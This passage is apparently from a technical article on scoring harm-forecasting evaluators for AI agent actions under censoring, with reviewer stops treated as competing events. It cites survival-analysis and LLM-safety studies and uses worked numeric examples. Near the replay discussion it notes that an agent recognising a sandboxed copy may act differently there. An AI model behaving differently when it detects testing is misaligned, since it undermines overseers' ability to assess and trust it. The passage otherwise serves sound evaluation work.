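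The same true forecast had scored 0.1023 with the Kaplan-Meier curve, so changing the curve moved its score by about 40 times the gap between the two forecasts' scores. Jonkers and colleagues conclude that misspecification damaged the rankings only mildly. But each of their false forecasts was distorted in the same way for all actions. A single G is most misleading when an evaluator's errors differ between well-followed and poorly followed actions, as Alder's and Birch's do.

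An analyst should therefore show the comparison under several models of follow-up. The table does this for the example with early dropouts. The middle row represents a model that pulls the estimate for each kind of action halfway towards the average, as many methods do to avoid overfitting.

| Model of follow-up | G(90), live | G(90), sandboxed | Alder's excess loss | Birch's excess loss | Total weight per 1,000 live actions |
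|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 500 |
| Halfway | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 667 |
| One curve per kind | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 1,000 |

The halfway model includes the right feature and still ranks Birch first. If the estimate for sandboxed actions is correct, Alder ranks first as long as the estimate for live actions is below 0.47. A buyer can then ask whether the company might have overestimated its follow-up of live actions by that much. Calculating the excess losses in the table requires the true risks, which nobody has in practice, but the difference between Alder's and Birch's excess losses in each row equals the difference between their scores. The last column can be calculated from the records alone, and it rules out the two models that rank Birch first.

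## When an action is stopped because it looked dangerous

If the records include the reason for each decision to stop following an action, weights based on those reasons can correct for the decisions. But human reviewers often halt an action for a reason that nobody wrote down.

Suppose 100 actions have identical recorded features, and 20 of them would cause harm by day 90 if nobody stopped them. On the first day, a reviewer looks at all 100, notices something odd about 10 of the 20 dangerous ones, and stops those 10. The other 10 dangerous actions cause harm in the following weeks, and the remaining 80 actions run past day 90 without harm.

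If the analyst treats the ten stopped actions as censored on day 1, 90 of the 100 actions remain under follow-up and G is 0.9. Each of these 90 then gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the weighted share of harm is 10/90, or 11 per cent. The table gives the Brier scores of three evaluators, each of which forecasts a single probability for all actions.

| Forecast | Score if the reviewer had stopped nothing | Score on harm as it happened | Score with censoring weights |
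|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1700 | 0.0900 | 0.0989 |
| 0.11 | 0.1681 | 0.0901 | 0.0988 |
| 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.1000 | 0.1067 |

The censoring weights are meant to recover the first column of scores, where 0.20 is the best forecast, but with these weights 0.20 ranks last. All of the harmless actions stayed in the records but only half of the dangerous ones did, so each recorded harm should get a weight of 2 and each harmless action a weight of 1. Weights computed from the recorded features cannot differ in this way, because all 100 actions have the same features. Log loss has the same problem.

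The three percentages are all correct, but they measure different things. Without intervention, 20 per cent of these actions would cause harm. With this reviewer, 10 per cent of them do. Among the actions the reviewer lets through, 11 per cent do, which is useful for deciding whether to trust an action that passed review.

### Censoring or competing event

The person who defines the outcome has to decide whether a stop counts as censoring or as a competing event. If it counts as censoring, T is the time at which the action would have caused harm if left alone, and the stop only prevents us from observing T. If it counts as a competing event, an action can end in harm or in a stop, whichever comes first, so a stopped action is known to have caused no harm.

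An insurer that covers the company as it currently operates needs the probability of harm under oversight, 10 per cent. A company that is thinking of removing the reviewer, or that uses an evaluator to decide which actions to review, needs the probability without intervention, 20 per cent. Suppose an action would certainly delete a database and the reviewer would certainly catch it. Its probability of harm under oversight is zero, but the company would lose the database if it skipped the review for that reason.

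A forecast of harm under oversight is also valid only for the oversight in place. If the reviewer learns to catch 15 of the 20 dangerous actions, the correct forecast falls from 10 to 5 per cent, even though the agents are as dangerous as before.

In the peer-to-peer loans studied by da Silva and Alvares, early repayment is the competing event, because a borrower who has repaid can no longer default. Treating early repayment as censoring raised the estimated 12-month default rate by 0.2 percentage points for the safest borrowers and 3.9 for the riskiest. Da Silva and Alvares call the difference a bias, which is correct for a lender who wants to know how many loans will default, but the comparison would be wrong for someone who wants to know how many would default if nobody could repay early.

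### A score for harm under oversight

For competing events, Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, propose a log loss with censoring weights. The evaluator gives three probabilities that add up to 1: F̂₁ that the action causes harm by τ, F̂₂ that somebody stops it by τ before it causes harm, and Ŝ that neither happens. One action scores

- −log F̂₁ / G(Y) if it caused harm by τ,
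- −log F̂₂ / G(Y) if somebody stopped it by τ,
- −log Ŝ / G(τ) if it was still open at τ,
- 0 if follow-up ended earlier for another reason.

Here G covers only those other reasons, such as an expired log. As with the Brier score, G cancels in the expected score, which leaves

−F₁ log F̂₁ − F₂ log F̂₂ − S log Ŝ.

Only the true probabilities minimize this, so the score is strictly proper at τ. The proof assumes that G is correct for each combination of features and that the remaining censoring is conditionally independent. In the example, where only the reviewer ends follow-up early, the true forecast of 0.10 for harm, 0.10 for a stop and 0.80 for neither scores 0.639. A forecast of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70 scores 0.677. It should score worse here, because 0.20 is the answer to the other question.

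This score uses the probabilities of outcomes by a fixed day, so it doesn't need a density as the log loss for censored records does. It does need G, and the evaluator must also forecast what the reviewer will do. The penalty can still be infinite. If the evaluator forecasts only harm, the analyst can use a version of the Brier score that counts stopped actions as harmless. Alberge and colleagues credit Rotraut Schoop and colleagues with extending the Brier score to competing events in 2011.

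Alberge and colleagues used their loss to train SurvivalBoost, a model made of many small decision trees. They compared it with other models on the records of about 470,000 breast-cancer patients, with causes of death divided into three groups. SurvivalBoost had the best integrated Brier score and the shortest training time. But for that comparison they took the weights from a single Kaplan-Meier curve, which is reliable only if follow-up does not vary with the patients' features. SurvivalBoost also updates its estimate of G from its own forecasts during training, so an analyst should not use that estimate when comparing SurvivalBoost with other evaluators.

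### Why the records cannot reveal the dependence

*Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data under missing cause* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) states that the basic quantities that data with competing events can identify are the probability of each event by a given time and the rate of each event among those still at risk. Both describe what happens with oversight in place, so neither gives the probability that an action would cause harm if no one intervened.

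The reason is a theorem by Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. However closely T and C are connected, some pair of independent times would produce the same records, meaning that every combination of Y and D would have the same probability. We can construct this pair by assuming that each day's rate of harm among actions still under follow-up also applies to the actions that have left, and by making the same assumption about the rate at which follow-up ends.

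In the independent version of the 100-action example, the reviewer stopped ten actions at random, and 11 per cent of all actions are dangerous. In another possible version, she stopped ten harmless actions, and only 10 per cent are dangerous. The records are not enough to tell either version from what really happened. More data would not help, since Tsiatis already assumes that the analyst knows the probabilities of all the records exactly.

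There is always some model that assumes independence and reproduces the data, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. Tsiatis observes that researchers often express satisfaction when they find such a fit.

He also shows how large the error can be. In one of his examples, the probability that T is later than t and C is later than s is

exp(−0.1t − 0.2s − 0.02ts).

The true probability of the event by time 10 is 0.63, but even a correct calculation gives 0.86 if it assumes that when subjects leave is independent of when the event would happen. The estimate is too high because the subjects who leave early tend to be those who would have gone longest without the event. An operator who stops watching the actions she considers safe would also overestimate the probability.

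### Bounds, and the comparisons they settle

If we assume nothing about the reviewer's judgment, the probability of harm without intervention could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all ten stopped actions were harmless, to 20 per cent, if all ten would have caused harm.

The bounds may be enough to choose between two evaluators. If each evaluator gives a single forecast for all 100 actions, the one closer to the true rate has the better Brier score, so the lower forecast is better when the true rate is below the midpoint of the two. For forecasts of 12 and 30 per cent, the midpoint is 21 per cent, which is above the upper bound, so 12 per cent is better however many of the stopped actions would have caused harm. For forecasts of 11 and 20 per cent, the midpoint is 15.5 per cent, so 11 per cent is better unless at least six of the ten stopped actions would have caused harm.

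When forecasts differ from action to action, the effect of the stopped actions on the comparison depends on how far the evaluators disagree about them. Suppose Alder's squared errors on the 90 known outcomes add up to 8.0 and Birch's to 9.5, giving Alder a lead of 1.5. If Alder gave each stopped action a 0.50 probability of harm and Birch gave it 0.45, Alder's lead on all 100 actions would be between 1.025 and 2.025, so Alder is better in every case. If Birch gave each one 0.20 instead, Alder's lead could range from −0.6 to 5.4, and Alder would be ahead if at least two of the ten stopped actions were really dangerous. A company may be able to tell whether at least two were dangerous even if it cannot say exactly how many were.

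With heavy censoring, worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, narrow them by assuming limits on a ratio. This ratio is the rate of harm on a given day among actions that have already left follow-up, divided by the rate among those still in it. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and ratios of zero and infinity give the worst-case bounds. If the analyst assumes that the ratio lies between one half and two, the bounds for the 100 actions shrink to 10.6 and 12.1 per cent. For the 20 per cent forecast to beat the 11 per cent one, the stopped actions would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the rest, which is quite possible if the reviewer is good at spotting dangerous actions.

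Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men from a prostate-cancer trial who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated heart attacks as the event and deaths from strokes and embolisms as censoring. The worst-case bounds on the probability of no fatal heart attack by 51 months were 0.17 and 0.43. Restricting the ratio to between one half and two narrowed them to 0.26 and 0.36. To choose a plausible range for the ratio, they suggest comparing the known risk factors of lost patients with those of patients who remained.

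They also calculated the error in the Kaplan-Meier estimate when the population contains groups with different risks. The error was usually small, and became noticeable only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to risk. In one such case, 67 per cent of outcomes were censored and the riskiest groups were lost fastest. The estimated probability of no event was 0.31, but the true probability was 0.20.

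### Joining T and C with a copula

Another approach is to assume a particular form of dependence. A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Here it turns S(t) and G(t) into the probability that an action is both harmless and under follow-up at t. Under independence, that probability is simply the product S(t)G(t). In the Archimedean family of copulas it is

φ⁻¹(φ(S(t)) + φ(G(t))),

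where φ is a fixed function with one adjustable number, θ, that sets the strength of the dependence.

With a copula in hand, the analyst can replace the Kaplan-Meier estimate with the copula-graphic estimate. Let N be the number of actions, nⱼ the number still followed just before the jth day on which harm occurs, and dⱼ the number that cause harm that day. Then

Ŝ(t) = φ⁻¹( sum over those days up to t of [φ((nⱼ − dⱼ)/N) − φ(nⱼ/N)] ).

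If φ(u) is −log u, this is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. For the Clayton copula, φ(u) = (u^(−θ) − 1)/θ. Among the 100 actions, the number still followed without harm falls from 90 to 80, so the estimate is

Ŝ(90) = (1 + 0.8^(−θ) − 0.9^(−θ))^(−1/θ).

As θ increases, the estimated probability of harm rises from 11 per cent towards the upper bound of 20 per cent.

In *Overcoming Dependent Censoring*, Lillelund and colleagues build a dependent Brier score on this estimate. For an action censored on day c, they fill in a harm time, namely the mean time to harm of actions that are still harmless on day c:

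c + (integral of Ŝ(t) from c onwards) / Ŝ(c).

They then compute an ordinary Brier score that gives an observed harm a weight of 1 and a censored action a weight of 1 − Ŝ(Y), so actions censored early have little weight. They also try an unweighted variant that counts each censored action as partly harmful, in proportion to its estimated chance of harm by the horizon. The table shows the results of these formulas for the 100 actions if follow-up of the 80 harmless ones ends after day 90. The rank correlation measures the strength of the assumed dependence.

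| Assumed rank correlation | Copula-graphic estimate of harm | Best-scoring forecast, partly harmful variant | Best-scoring forecast, dependent Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 53% |
| 0.50 | 13.2% | 11.3% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 16.4% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Close to 1 | 20.0% | 12.0% | 38% |

The last column is far too high because an action still open at the freeze also has D = 0. Its weight is 1 − Ŝ(Y), which is tiny when harm is rare, even though the action was known to be harmless on day 90. With a rank correlation of 0.50, the 80 harmless actions together weigh 10.6, barely more than the ten harms. The ten stopped actions have a weight of zero because no harm had occurred by the day they were stopped.

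The partly harmful variant avoids this but stays close to 11 per cent. It assigns each stopped action the average risk of all actions that were harmless on day 1, although assuming dependence here means assuming that stopped actions are riskier than average. So even the correct copula does not lead to the correct forecast. Lillelund and colleagues prove that their filled-in times approach the intended values in large samples if the copula is right, but they state that the proof does not cover the Brier score computed from the real harm times.

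### How the dependent Brier score performed

The events in their experiments are mostly more common than harm caused by AI actions. In the first experiment, they simulated ten sets of 10,000 records, fitted a Cox model, and gave the dependent score the correct copula. With half of the outcomes censored, the standard score's error grew as the dependence became stronger, while the dependent score's error stayed fairly stable and was lower or comparable.

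The new score remained less sensitive to dependence even with a wrong copula. But its error was not always smallest when the assumed strength of dependence was correct. The score is generally slightly too high, and assuming stronger dependence can offset this, so a small error does not show that the assumed strength is right.

The second experiment started from 12 real data sets, mostly medical, with between 500 and about 100,000 records. The researchers fitted one model to the event times and another to the censoring times, and drew new times from both so that every true outcome was known. They then hid some of the features to make the event and censoring times dependent, and scored five kinds of survival model. The table gives the average absolute error of each version of the integrated Brier score.

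| Version | All features kept | Random quarter of features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier weights | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Weights from a Cox model | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| Copula-graphic, every record weighted equally | 0.097 | 0.105 |
| Copula-graphic, with lower weights for early censoring | 0.089 | 0.096 |

Across the four ways of selecting features, the equally weighted version reduced the error by 4 to 8 per cent and the full version by 12 to 16 per cent. Some of this reduction is probably unrelated to dependence. The researchers had drawn the two times from models that used all the features, so when they kept all the features, weights based on them should have been nearly right. But the error with those weights was 0.100, and the full version reduced it by about as much as when they kept only the five or ten most predictive features.

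A buyer would care more about how the scores rank the models. Lillelund and colleagues checked how often each score put at least two of the three truly best models in its top three. Kaplan-Meier weights succeeded in 448 of 480 runs (93 per cent), and the full dependent score succeeded in 382 (80 per cent). Choosing three of the five models at random would succeed 70 per cent of the time. On two of the data sets, one of employees and one of hospital patients, the full dependent score succeeded in 13 of 40 runs, well below chance.

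This favours the standard weights, but all five models assumed independent censoring, so their errors were probably similar. In their position paper, Lillelund and colleagues reject the general argument that censoring bias is shared by all models and so does not affect comparisons. A model designed for dependent censoring may forecast better without scoring better, as with the evaluator that correctly predicts 20 per cent. An evaluator trained on the reviewer's records as though the stops were ordinary censoring would learn to predict 11 per cent, and the standard score would favour it.

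### Choosing the strength of dependence

The main objection to copula-based scores is that they require the analyst to assume a copula, which the position paper calls a strong and typically unverifiable assumption. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring* advises fitting several copulas along with models for T and C, choosing the combination with the best likelihood on held-out records, and assuming independence if no copula does better. But by Tsiatis's theorem, for any copula model, some independent model fits equally well. A copula therefore fits better than independence only because of the shapes the analyst allowed for the distributions of T and C, and allowing different shapes could change the choice.

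Lillelund and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the true copula, and recommend repeating the comparison with several copula families and strengths of dependence. When da Silva and Alvares did this for the hard-drive model, using the copula-graphic estimate for G in the usual weights, the integrated Brier score rose from 0.044 under independence to 0.053 at a rank correlation of 0.75. That test included only one model, so it could not show whether a ranking would change. For the 100 actions, if the copula-graphic estimate is taken as the true rate of harm, the 20 per cent forecast starts to score better than the 11 per cent one at a rank correlation of about 0.70.

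Unlike a hospital, a developer can sometimes get evidence of what stopped actions would have done by replaying them in a copy of the system, where they can do no real damage. If three of the ten are replayed and two cause harm in the copy, the bounds narrow from 10–20 per cent to 12–19 per cent. This works only to the extent that the copy behaves like the real system, and an agent that recognises the copy may act differently in it.

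## What a small number of observed harms can show

Suppose a developer follows every action for the full 90 days, stops none of them and discovers every harm as soon as it happens. No outcome is missing, so the ordinary Brier score needs no weights. The score may still fail to distinguish a good evaluator from a useless one, because the test may contain very few harms. If 1 per cent of actions cause harm, a test of 100 actions contains no harm 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). In those tests, an evaluator that always predicts a zero probability of harm gets a perfect score.

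A record with no observed harms is weak evidence that the actions are safe. Even if each action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, 300 actions will all be harmless about 5 per cent of the time.

### One achievement in three scores

Larger tests contain more harms, but the evaluators' scores stay close together. Suppose one evaluator flags a twentieth of the actions, and a team that reviewed only those would catch half of all harms. The evaluator correctly gives each flagged action a 10 per cent probability of harm and every other action 0.53 per cent. The table compares its expected scores with those of two evaluators that each give every action the same forecast.

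| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Always 1 per cent | 0.0099 | 0.0560 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent for a twentieth, 0.53 per cent for the rest | 0.00947 | 0.0475 | 0.73 |

Compared with always forecasting 1 per cent, the third forecast improves the Brier score by 4.3 per cent and the log loss by 15 per cent, and it raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.73. The Brier gain looks small because most of the baseline score of 0.0099 is unavoidable. Nine in ten of the actions with a 10 per cent risk turn out to be harmless, and the risk alone doesn't show which. A buyer who saw only this gain might reject a useful evaluator. The AUC looks impressive because it doesn't account for how rare harm is, so a buyer who saw only the 0.73 wouldn't learn that nine in ten of the evaluator's alarms will be false.

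The Brier gain is also hard to establish. In a test of 1,000 actions, about ten of them harmful, the expected gain is 0.00043 and its standard error is 0.00039. The better evaluator would score worse than the constant forecast in about one in eight such tests. A test would need about 6,400 actions, about 64 of them harmful, to have an 80 per cent chance that the 95 per cent interval for the gain lies entirely above zero.

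Nearly all of this noise (97 per cent of the variance) comes from the number of harms among the actions that the evaluator picked out. Each of those harms improves the evaluator's total by 0.17 relative to the constant forecast, whereas a harmless action changes it by at most 0.01. Adding thousands of harmless actions would therefore not make the comparison much more reliable.

It takes fewer harms to show with the AUC that an evaluator is better than chance. With ten harms, the standard error is about 0.08, so an AUC of 0.73 is almost three standard errors above 0.50. But this test is easier, because the actions the evaluator picked out only have to be riskier than the rest. For the evaluator to get the better Brier score, the harm rate among those actions also has to be closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, which takes at least three harms among 50 such actions.

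Two good evaluators are harder to tell apart, because only the harms on which they disagree can help show which is better. Suppose they gave similar forecasts for seven of the ten harms, and one of them gave the higher forecast for each of the other three. If they were equally good, one or the other would still have the higher forecast for all three a quarter of the time.

### What the weights cost

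Censoring reduces the number of known outcomes, and unequal weights make those outcomes less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted actions that would give the same precision. For the eight actions at day 90, it is 64/14.06, or about 4.6. Five outcomes are known, so the unequal weights cost less than half an action, and the rest of the loss comes from the three missing outcomes.

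When harm is rare, the effective sample size for all the records can be misleading. Suppose a company follows all of its 900 code changes but only 10 of its 100 web requests, so each followed web request has a weight of 10. Nine code changes and one followed web request cause harm. The effective sample size is 526 for all the records but only 361/109 = 3.3 for the ten harms. The second figure matters more because most of the noise comes from the harms, and the one harmful web request has more weight than the nine harmful code changes combined.

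The analyst can limit the influence of any one action by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, the effective number of harms rises from 3.3 to 5.8. But each followed web request now represents five requests instead of ten, so the score is for a company with half as many web requests. This bias improves the score of an evaluator whose mistakes are mostly about web requests. In Kvamme and Borgan's music-streaming data, the choice of cap affected the ranking, so the analyst should choose the cap before looking at the scores.

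Shortening the horizon also reduces the largest weights. The table shows the effect for the eight actions.

| Horizon (days) | Known outcomes | Harms counted | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 2 | 1.17 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 1.46 | 5.9 |
| 90 | 5 | 3 | 2.19 | 4.6 |
| 110 | 4 | 3 | 4.38 | 2.7 |

A shorter horizon adds no bias, unlike a cap, but it changes the outcome being predicted to harm within a shorter time. Fewer harms occur in that time, so when harm is rare, the shortest horizon may not give the most reliable comparison.

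### An interval for the difference

Someone choosing between two evaluators needs an interval for the difference between their scores, not a separate interval for each score. Both evaluators are scored on the same actions, and an unexpected harm usually worsens both scores, so much of the noise cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

The usual method is the bootstrap. From n records, the analyst draws n at random with replacement, so some actions appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst fits G to this sample and computes the difference between the two evaluators' weighted scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences forms the interval.

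G should be estimated again in each bootstrap sample, unless the company set it by design. Reusing the original estimate would add variation to the interval that the real procedure doesn't have. For example, a bootstrap sample of the eight actions might contain A7 twice and leave out A6, whose follow-up ended on day 80. Estimating G from this sample gives 0.69 at day 90, so each of the three harmless actions (A8 and two copies of A7) has a weight of 1.46, and the weights in the sample add up to 8. With the original estimate of 0.46, each of the three would have a weight of 2.19 and the total would be 10.2.

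Birch's Brier score on the eight actions was better than Alder's by 0.024. Even if we treat the weights as known, the standard error of that difference is about 0.09, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.15 in Alder's favour to 0.20 in Birch's.

The bootstrap can only reuse observed harms. If the log contains no harm from web requests, no bootstrap sample will contain one either, and the interval will not reflect how badly an evaluator might predict such harms. When several harms share a cause, the analyst should resample whole incidents instead of single actions. For example, if one faulty tool caused six of the ten harms, the log contains only five independent incidents.

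Simulations by Karim give an idea of how much data is needed to compare concordance. Each sample had 150 patients, about 30 per cent of them censored, which left roughly 100 events, far more than the ten harms in the example. A new index had a true advantage of about 0.03 over the standard one. Even when only one version of the new index was tested and the false-alarm rate was held at 5 per cent, the better methods detected this advantage only about 15 per cent of the time.

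Picking the best of many versions makes the winner's result least reliable when the versions are about equally good. With 20 similar versions and real health-survey records, Karim found that the usual 95 per cent interval for the winner contained the true difference in only 82 to 89 per cent of samples, whether the samples had 150 people or 1,200. When the versions differed more in quality, that share rose from 89 to 96 per cent as the samples grew. Successive versions of one harm evaluator are probably more like the first case.

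### Four models of Huntington disease

Grosser and colleagues compared four published models that predict when carriers of the Huntington gene will be diagnosed. They used the records of 3,113 people in ENROLL-HD, an international study that none of the models was built on. None of these people had a diagnosis when they joined. During follow-up 725 received one, and the other 77 per cent were censored. They tested each model with its published coefficients and again with coefficients fitted to ENROLL-HD. In the second test, they repeatedly fitted the models to four fifths of the records and scored them on the remaining fifth.

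With the new coefficients, Uno's index ranged from 0.80 for the CAP model, which uses only age and a genetic measurement, to 0.86 for the MRS model, which adds several motor and cognitive assessments. PIN, which uses fewer of these assessments, came second, and the Langbehn model was nearly tied with CAP. Ranking the models by AUC gave the same order, even though Uno's index handles censoring with weights and the AUC was calculated from Kaplan-Meier curves for the people above and below each risk threshold.

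The order also matched that of a 2019 study in which Jane Paulsen and colleagues compared three of the models. They ignored censoring and tested the models on data used to build them, but correcting both faults did not change the ranking. This is probably because the models, unlike evaluators P and Q, kept the same order at every time point, so giving more weight to early or late events could not reverse it.

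The results do not include intervals for the differences between models. With 725 diagnoses, the gap of 0.06 between MRS and CAP is probably real, but the order of CAP and Langbehn could easily be due to chance. In a log with only ten harms, the standard error of each model's result might be about 0.08, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

Grosser and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked people, which suits their aim of choosing whom to recruit for a trial. They did not compute a Brier score. Their warning about trial sizes is harder to interpret than their ranking. They calculated that a three-year trial of a treatment that halves the rate of diagnosis needs 77 patients in each arm, while the 2019 study had calculated 67. But they changed both the data and the method, so the difference can't be attributed to censoring alone.

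### Censoring set by the experimenter

Researchers have also applied survival analysis to AI systems. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) give a language model the same prompt repeatedly and count the responses up to the first unsafe one. That count is T, and C is the maximum number of responses they allow for the prompt. They fix C before sampling, so censoring is conditionally independent by design and G is known exactly.

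A developer that follows a random sample of its actions also knows G by design, but still has to decide how many of each kind to follow. Davidov and colleagues face the same choice because they can do a full run for only some of their prompts, which they select at random. Suppose a full run takes 100 responses for one prompt and 400 for another, and the budget for the two together is 200 responses on average. If the expected budget is split equally, the first prompt is selected with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/4, so their weights are 1 and 4. Their method would use probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The expected number of responses is the same, but the weights are 1.5 and 3, so both the average and the largest weight are smaller.

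The method also limits the length of a run, which limits the weights. If the limit is ten times the average budget per prompt, no weight can exceed 10. In this design, capping the weights amounts to shortening the horizon. In simulations, a higher limit supported stronger claims about how long a prompt would stay safe, but the reliability of those claims varied more from run to run.

Each claim is a lower bound on how many responses to a prompt should occur before an unsafe one. The bounds are meant to hold for 90 per cent of prompts. The researchers tested them on a public set of 99,442 prompts, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and about 30 million responses. The bounds held for close to 90 per cent of prompts at every budget. A simpler design, which set the length of each run at random without regard to the prompt, missed the target when the budget was small.

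The share of bounds that hold is called coverage, and it is not a proper score. An evaluator could give a random tenth of the prompts an enormous bound and all the others a bound of 1, which always holds. They would reach 90 per cent coverage with a high average bound while knowing nothing about the prompts. Davidov and colleagues' method doesn't do this, but they warn that the guarantee applies to all prompts together. Someone who picks the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90 per cent of those bounds will hold.

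The event in this study is a toxicity score above 0.5 from an automatic classifier. The researchers treat the classifier's labels as correct but acknowledge that some may be wrong. An event can be recorded without anyone reading the unsafe response or being harmed by it. The waiting time is measured in responses, which a developer can generate in minutes, whereas the harm from a code change may take weeks to appear.

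Sampling only a few responses can still hide most of the risk, as a short horizon can. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent when sampled 10,000 times per request. Two of the models also changed places in the safety ranking as the number of responses grew. Here too, "harmful" means that an automatic judge labelled the answer harmful, not that anyone was harmed.

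### Conversations with a fixed end

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) study how long language models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it, using 36,951 conversational turns from nine models. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct and followed each for up to eight further rounds. The event is the first answer that departs from the correct one, and they treat a conversation with no such answer by round 8 as censored.

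Every conversation has the same maximum length, so Harrell's index needs no censoring weights here. It ranged from 0.845 for a random survival forest to 0.874 for the best accelerated failure time models, in which features stretch or shrink the time to the event. But the models' features summarized each conversation. If those summaries included rounds after the first wrong answer, the models used information that an evaluator would not have when making a forecast.

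The integrated Brier score ranged from 0.175 for the best accelerated failure time model to 0.344 for a Cox model. Li and colleagues conclude that the accelerated failure time models are much better calibrated, but some of these models' round-by-round scores are implausibly good. Two of them score 0.000 at round 8, which would require predicting almost every outcome correctly. In a related test, 52 of 140 held-out conversations never reached a wrong answer. With that split, giving every conversation the same forecast would score at least 0.23 at round 8.

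A likely explanation is that the calculation left out the conversations that never failed, though this is only an inference. A forecast of certain failure would then get a perfect score at round 8, just as a forecast of certain harm does when an analyst drops the open cases. The Cox models may have scored worse because they correctly gave some conversations a chance of lasting. Li and colleagues do not say how they treated the conversations that never failed, so their Brier scores are weak evidence about which model forecasts better.

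The event is again far from harm. A model abandoned a correct answer to an exam-style question, but nobody acted on the mistake. The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they discovered failures without delay, and no reviewer stopped a conversation because it looked dangerous. The study therefore can't test how late discovery or dependent censoring affects forecasts or scores.

Failures in this study were also far more common than harm is likely to be. Li and colleagues tested one of their models as an alarm on the 140 conversations. It warned before the first wrong answer in 76 per cent of the 88 that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19 per cent of the 52 that did not. About seven in eight of the conversations with an alarm therefore went on to fail. If only 1 per cent of conversations failed and the alarm's two rates stayed the same, about one in 26 of the conversations with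 an alarm would go on to fail.
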